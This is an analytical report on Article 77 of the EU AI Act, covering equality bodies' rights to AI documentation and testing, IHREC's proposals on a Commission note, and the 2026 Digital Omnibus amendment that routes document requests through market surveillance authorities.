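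The best argument for leaving plain-language versions out of the draft is that Article 77 gives access to documents that companies already have to keep. A plain-language version would be a new document that someone has to pay for, and a provider writing it could leave out anything awkward. These are good reasons to insist on the original file as well, but not to ignore the article's wording. The amendment now requires a "machine-readable" format, which helps data scientists more than lawyers and leaves the dispute over language unresolved.

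**Insufficient documents.** IHREC does not cite a definition of "insufficient" from the draft and proposes its own. Documents would be insufficient if facts needed to assess an infringement, such as the origin of the data or error rates for each protected group, were missing, unclear or inconsistent. Inaccessible documents would always count as insufficient. Equinet tried to get a similar rule into the Act in 2023 but failed.

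A narrower reading has practical advantages, because tests take time and money, and a body that cannot follow a file can first ask the provider, through the authority, to explain it. If the explanation does not help, IHREC's argument becomes much stronger. Missing error rates are a safer ground for requesting a test than a file that is hard to follow, because an explanation cannot supply figures that the provider never produced.

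Under the draft, the authority would consult the equality body on the test plan, keep in touch with a contact person there during the test, and share detailed outputs and conclusions, subject to confidentiality. IHREC wanted engagement at every stage of testing. The draft already gives equality bodies a fairly generous role, and it fits the text of the Act, which makes the authority responsible for organising the test. It would also be impractical for technicians to consult the equality body on every change of settings.

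But some changes during a test affect what it can prove. In the logistics company's case, the authority might cut the sample from 2,000 applications to 100 to save time. With so few applicants, even the original gap in shortlisting rates, 30% for men and 18% for women, could be due to chance. A contact person who only receives updates could not prevent this. A sensible compromise would require the authority to get the equality body's agreement, or at least its comments, before changing the sample, the groups or the measure of fairness.

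The draft defined a "reasonable time" for tests by their urgency and complexity and by the authority's capacity. IHREC wanted the severity of the risk and the effect on people to count, and asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent cases. It proposed that authorities notify Article 77 bodies of serious incidents on the same or the next working day. It also wanted referrals before an authority decides whether to open a formal evaluation.

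A non-binding note cannot create a deadline that the Act lacks, and a fixed limit might lead to quick and superficial tests. But capacity is a bad criterion for a "reasonable" time, because the less a government spends on its authority, the longer that time becomes, and a complainant's time limit for going to court may expire in the meantime. Indicative limits, which an authority could exceed if it explained why, would meet most of IHREC's concern without being presented as law.

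IHREC pointed out that the draft had no mechanism for coordination between Article 77 bodies, of which Ireland has nine. It feared both duplicate requests and inaction, and proposed a single national gateway, run through the market surveillance system, that would pass notifications to every body concerned. This proposal is in some tension with IHREC's objection, in the same letter, to making market surveillance authorities gatekeepers for documents. However, the gateway would pass on notifications and help the bodies cooperate, and IHREC did not propose that it should approve requests.

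The Commission could reply that one model would hardly suit both Latvia, with one body, and Germany, with 20. Shrishak and Pénicaud also say that Article 77 bodies need a legal basis before they can share information with each other. That basis has to come from national law, not a note, but the note could still have recommended such a law.

No final version of the revised note appears to be public. If the Commission finishes the note, it will have to rewrite more than IHREC requested, because the article that the draft interpreted has since changed. For example, IHREC wanted confirmation that bodies could use Article 77 to approach companies directly, which the amended text no longer allows. For now, an equality body that disagrees with an authority about "close involvement" can rely only on the text of the Act and any agreement between the two.

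### Staff, money and cases

IHREC also wanted the note to acknowledge that Article 77 gives equality bodies more work, and that Member States must fund it. Figures on equality bodies' current resources are scarce. The starkest comparison comes from Spain, which may be an extreme case. Its 2022 budget allocated €5 million to set up the AI supervisory agency, AESIA. A law of July 2022 also provided for an independent equality authority within six months, but the government had not created it when Capellà i Ricart wrote in 2025.

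France provides expertise more cheaply through PEReN, a government unit of around 20 data scientists available to all central agencies and regulators, including the Defender of Rights. Shrishak and Pénicaud see this as a good model if safeguards protect the equality body's independence. Those safeguards would matter most in a case against the government, since PEReN belongs to the economy ministry.

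Equality bodies may lack good complaint records as well as data scientists. Unia's complaint form has a field to record whether AI was involved, but it is buried so deep that people easily overlook it. Staff may also fail to notice that several complaints concern the same organisation. A body with these problems could miss the pattern that would justify a document request. Asking employers may not help, because the Swedish Equality Ombudsman found in 2023 that employers were using AI and other automated decision-making without realising it. An employer could therefore honestly tell a caseworker that it had not used AI and be wrong.

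Better figures may come from an EU regulation's indicators of how equality bodies function, which were drafted after consultation with Equinet. Equinet's AI work depends on outside money. A German agency paid for the handbook, and a UK research programme supported the webinars and the work on standards.

Equality bodies have experience with AI cases. Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* page mentions cases about insurance and banking algorithms, access to education, facial recognition and a dating app. These cases show that equality bodies can pursue such matters under national law, but they predate the Article 77 powers, so they can't be used to test the advice on document requests or "close involvement".

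The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated possible systemic discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system on its own initiative. The work took so many resources that the institute now plans a permanent framework for cases based on data, and would ideally train its lawyers and hire data scientists to run it.

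## The 2026 amendment that sends requests through market surveillance authorities

The version of Article 77 that Equinet had lobbied over gave equality bodies a right to documents without specifying whom they should ask. A few days before that right began to apply, the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the article so that requests go to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if it does not already have them. Equinet and ENNHRI opposed the change. How much equality bodies lost depends largely on their powers under national law.

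### The old and new wording

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks deletions from the Act in red and additions in green. For Article 77, the main points are these:

| Point | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a request for documents | Not specified, but the body had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request | The market surveillance authority |
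| AI systems covered | High-risk uses in Annex III | No restriction |
| What the body can obtain | "Documentation" | "Information or documentation" |
| Format | "Accessible language and format" | "Accessible language and machine-readable format by electronic means" |
| Speed of the answer | No rule | "Without undue delay" |
| The body's other powers | Not mentioned | Unaffected |
| Systems it can ask to have tested | High-risk only | High-risk only |

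Most of the dispute was about the change in the first row. Under the 2024 text, the market surveillance authority would only have been told about a request, but now it handles the request and passes on the documents.

The change in the second row is a gain for equality bodies, and IHREC welcomed it but opposed the new route. Suppose a device for detecting skin cancer misses more tumours on dark skin. The device is high-risk under Annex I of the Act because it is a medical device, so the right to documents covers it in the new version but did not in the 2024 version.

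Equality bodies can now also request a provider's explanation of why its recruitment tool is not high-risk. Providers that rely on this exemption must still write that explanation, but under the old text they could have argued that the tool fell outside Article 77. An equality body still can't ask for a test of the tool unless it first persuades the market surveillance authority that the provider misclassified it.

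New paragraph 1a requires the market surveillance authority to grant access, and 1b requires the authority and the equality body to help each other. In 1a, "without undue delay" comes right after the clause about requesting documents from the company, so an authority could argue that the phrase covers only that step. Recital 36 applies it to the authority's whole response, which is the more sensible reading.

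### From the Commission's proposal to the May deal

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 already contained the new route, the wider scope and both new paragraphs, but no time limit or protection for the bodies' independence.

By 18 February 2026 the Council's draft had an extra sentence, under which the article does not affect the bodies' competences, tasks, powers or independence. Twenty-one governments sent comments on that draft, which appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Only three of them commented on the wording of Article 77:

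- Austria opposed the new route and proposed that bodies request documents from providers or deployers.
- Germany wanted it to be clear that the extra sentence covered the whole article, including the new paragraphs.
- Latvia wanted the article itself to state that bodies keep any power they have to question companies directly.

Latvia warned of "delays, information filtering, dependency on MSA [market surveillance authority] capacity". Equinet and ENNHRI used almost the same words in their joint statement two weeks later. An earlier version of the networks' text had probably reached the Latvian government, so their lobbying seems to have had some effect inside the Council, though it did not change the result there. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reports that the Member States' ambassadors adopted a common position on 13 March, and it included neither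 Austria's proposal nor Latvia's.

Parliament also accepted the new route. Its position of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), added the electronic format and the words "without undue delay". It also required the two sides to respect each other's independence when they cooperate. Paragraph 1ba would have required requests for assistance to state their purpose and reasons.

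PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. A comparison table from the next day, by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, shows that for Article 77 they chose the Council's sentence on the bodies' powers, which covers the whole article, over Parliament's, which covered only paragraph 1. They also accepted Parliament's additions on format, speed and independence, and dropped paragraph 1ba.

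The dropped paragraph, 1ba, is relevant to the dispute over whether a request for documents must give reasons. Its wording matches a rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on cooperation between data protection authorities, so Parliament had an existing model for requiring reasons. An equality body can now point out that lawmakers considered this requirement and left it out. The argument is limited because 1ba covered requests for assistance in general and the table does not show why lawmakers dropped it.

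Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The case for a single channel

The Commission explained in a recital that it wanted to clarify the scope of cooperation between the authorities and which bodies benefit from it, and to strengthen that cooperation by sending all requests to one place. Paragraph 1b adds the aim of "streamlining procedures".

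A single channel can reduce duplication. In the Greek example, the ministry can now send the translation tool's technical file once, to the market surveillance authority, instead of answering four bodies separately.

The change gives requests more force, which is a better argument for it than the one in the recital. The 2024 text gave equality bodies a right to documents but placed no matching duty on providers, as Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had objected. A market surveillance authority can demand documents, and the Act provides for fines if a company gives it incorrect or misleading information. Companies are therefore less likely to ignore a request from the authority than one from a small equality body.

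Austria doubted that regulators should use their powers to help other bodies in this way. In its comments to the Council of the EU, it said that requiring an authority to inspect a company's premises to help another body check advertising rules, for example, would be "highly questionable from a procedural perspective". Paragraph 1a mentions only requesting information from the company, so an authority would have a reasonable defence for refusing to carry out an inspection, but a much weaker one for refusing to ask for a document.

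Austria also denied that the new route simplifies anything for companies, which would now always deal with two authorities instead of one. This objection is fair when one body investigates one company, but it weakens as more bodies request the same file, and Austria has 19 bodies on its list.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, backed the move to closer cooperation through a central contact point. They wanted the law to make clear that this left their powers and independence intact. Data protection authorities have less reason to worry about the new route because the GDPR already lets them order companies to hand over information, while many equality bodies have no comparable power.

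### The objections of Equinet and ENNHRI

The two networks issued their statement on 12 March 2026. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights forwarded it to the Dutch Senate the next day, as a follow-up to *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026). The senators were due to question ministers about the Dutch position on 17 March. By then the ambassadors had adopted the Council's position, so the statement could influence only Parliament and the final negotiations.

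Equinet and ENNHRI criticised the Commission's proposal, which lacked the safeguards that the Council and Parliament were adding. They recommended that bodies keep direct access to documents and warned that the new route would create several risks.

The amendment slows every request by adding at least one step, and usually two when the authority has to obtain the file from the company. Parliament's phrase "without undue delay" helps, but a fixed deadline would be safer for an equality body whose complainant has only a few months to go to court. In countries that have not yet set up a market surveillance authority, requests are delayed indefinitely.

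An authority might filter what it passes on, for example by sending a summary of a provider's bias tests without the detailed results. The equality body could notice some gaps, because Annex IV lists what a technical file must contain. It has no similar list for other material, such as complaints about a system or the authority's correspondence with the provider. Nothing in the article allows an authority to withhold documents that the body needs for its mandate, but the body first has to know that they exist.

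**Dependence.** An equality body's request depends on what the statement calls the authority's "capacity and willingness to act". This seems the most serious of the three risks, since Article 77 has no procedure for unanswered requests. The body would presumably have to take the authority to a national court, even though it will need that authority's cooperation in later cases.

The networks also objected to the phrase "subject to the conditions specified in this Article" in paragraph 1a, because it suggests unspecified limits on access. This worry seems exaggerated, since the conditions the article specifies, such as necessity and the limits of the body's jurisdiction, were already in the 2024 text.

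Their main legal argument was that the proposal could conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, which requires effective access to the documents needed to establish discrimination. Latvia made the same argument. The two laws can coexist as long as the amendment leaves intact the powers that national law grants under Article 8, which the final text does. A conflict could still arise if a government claimed that the Article 77 route was enough to comply with Article 8. That claim would be weak, because Article 77 covers only material that exists because of the AI Act, which excludes records such as an employer's interview notes or pay records.

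The networks cited the Paris Principles, the UN standards for national human rights institutions. The committee that accredits these institutions expects them to have free access to documents without prior written notice. A request through another authority can't meet that standard, so these institutions also have to rely on national law.

The statement's recommendations on other parts of the AI Act had mixed results. Providers that declare a system not to be high-risk must still register it in the EU database, with less detail than before. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also kept the "strictly necessary" condition for using sensitive data to detect bias. But they postponed the high-risk duties and weakened companies' duty to train their staff in AI. For equality bodies, keeping the registration requirement may matter as much as the wording of Article 77, because they can use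 the database to find out which systems to ask about.

### Direct requests to companies

In December 2025 IHREC wrote that the proposal would prevent bodies from requesting information directly from providers and deployers. Under recital 36 of the final text, however, bodies "retain any power they have to directly request information from operators", whether that power comes from their mandate or from other EU or national law.

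The sentence probably originated in the Council. In February, Latvia described its own, almost identical sentence as consistent with the draft recital, and Parliament's March position has nearly the same wording. Latvia wanted the sentence in the article because a recital guides interpretation but does not create rights. The placement matters less because the binding text of paragraph 1 also protects the bodies' powers, so a company would have a weak case for refusing a lawful request made under national law on the ground that Article 77 now exists.

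Whether the amendment removed anything else depends on what the 2024 text meant. On a broad reading, the text gave every eligible body a new right against companies, even if the body had none under national law. The Commission's 2024 interpretative note supports this reading, because it describes the powers as coming directly from the Act. On a narrow reading, a body could approach a company only if its national powers allowed it to. IHREC's letter contains elements of both readings, because it calls the right "autonomous" but says bodies can exercise it by direct contact where this is consistent with their national powers.

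France and Germany, two of the countries in Capellà i Ricart's comparison, show the difference in practice. The French Defender of Rights keeps its national power to demand documents and can also use the new route, so it has lost almost nothing on either reading. The German federal commissioner had a right to information only from federal public bodies. On the broad reading, the commissioner would have gained a right to request files from a private software company, which the amendment took away, while on the narrow reading that right never existed.

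Even on the broad reading, the German commissioner is not clearly worse off. The commissioner loses a right that had no clear means of enforcement and gains a route through a regulator that can put pressure on the company. Whether the new route is more useful depends on how well the regulator does its job. The difference between the two countries may also shrink as Member States apply the inquiry powers in the Standards Directives.

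Even a strong equality body's national powers may not be enough to obtain a provider's technical file. In a recruitment case, the body normally investigates the employer, which may never have seen the file. If the body's powers do not extend to the software company, or the company is based abroad, the market surveillance authority may be the only practical route to the file.

### Requests about systems that the AI Office supervises

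The Act does not expressly specify who answers an Article 77 request when the AI Office is the supervisor. The AI Office can be the supervisor when a company builds a recruitment or education tool on its own general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise tools that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves, as well as tools for the courts.

In February 2026, Austria proposed closing the gap with a clause applying Article 77 to the AI Office, with the Office acting as the market surveillance authority. The final regulation has no such clause. Lawmakers may have thought it unnecessary, or they may not have wanted to give the Office this duty.

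The first explanation seems more likely, given the responsibilities that recital 33 assigns to the Office. The new rules on serious incidents also support it. Providers of these systems report incidents to the Office, and most of Article 73 applies with the necessary changes. That includes the duty to inform Article 77 bodies, so lawmakers apparently expected the Office to deal with them. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the Office must also answer their requests for documents, although Article 75a gives the Office only the powers of a market surveillance authority and does not mention its duties.

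If the Office refused, an equality body could ask its national authority, which still supervises an employer that merely uses the tool. That authority could request the employer's logs and instructions for use, but the provider's technical file would be harder to get. When the Office demands information from a company, it sends a copy to the authority in the company's home Member State, or in the state of its legal representative. A Slovenian equality body investigating a tool from a company in Ireland might therefore have to ask the Slovenian authority to get information from the Irish one.

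Until the Office or a court settles the question, the equality body could send its request to both the Office and its national authority and ask each to confirm in writing which documents it will provide.
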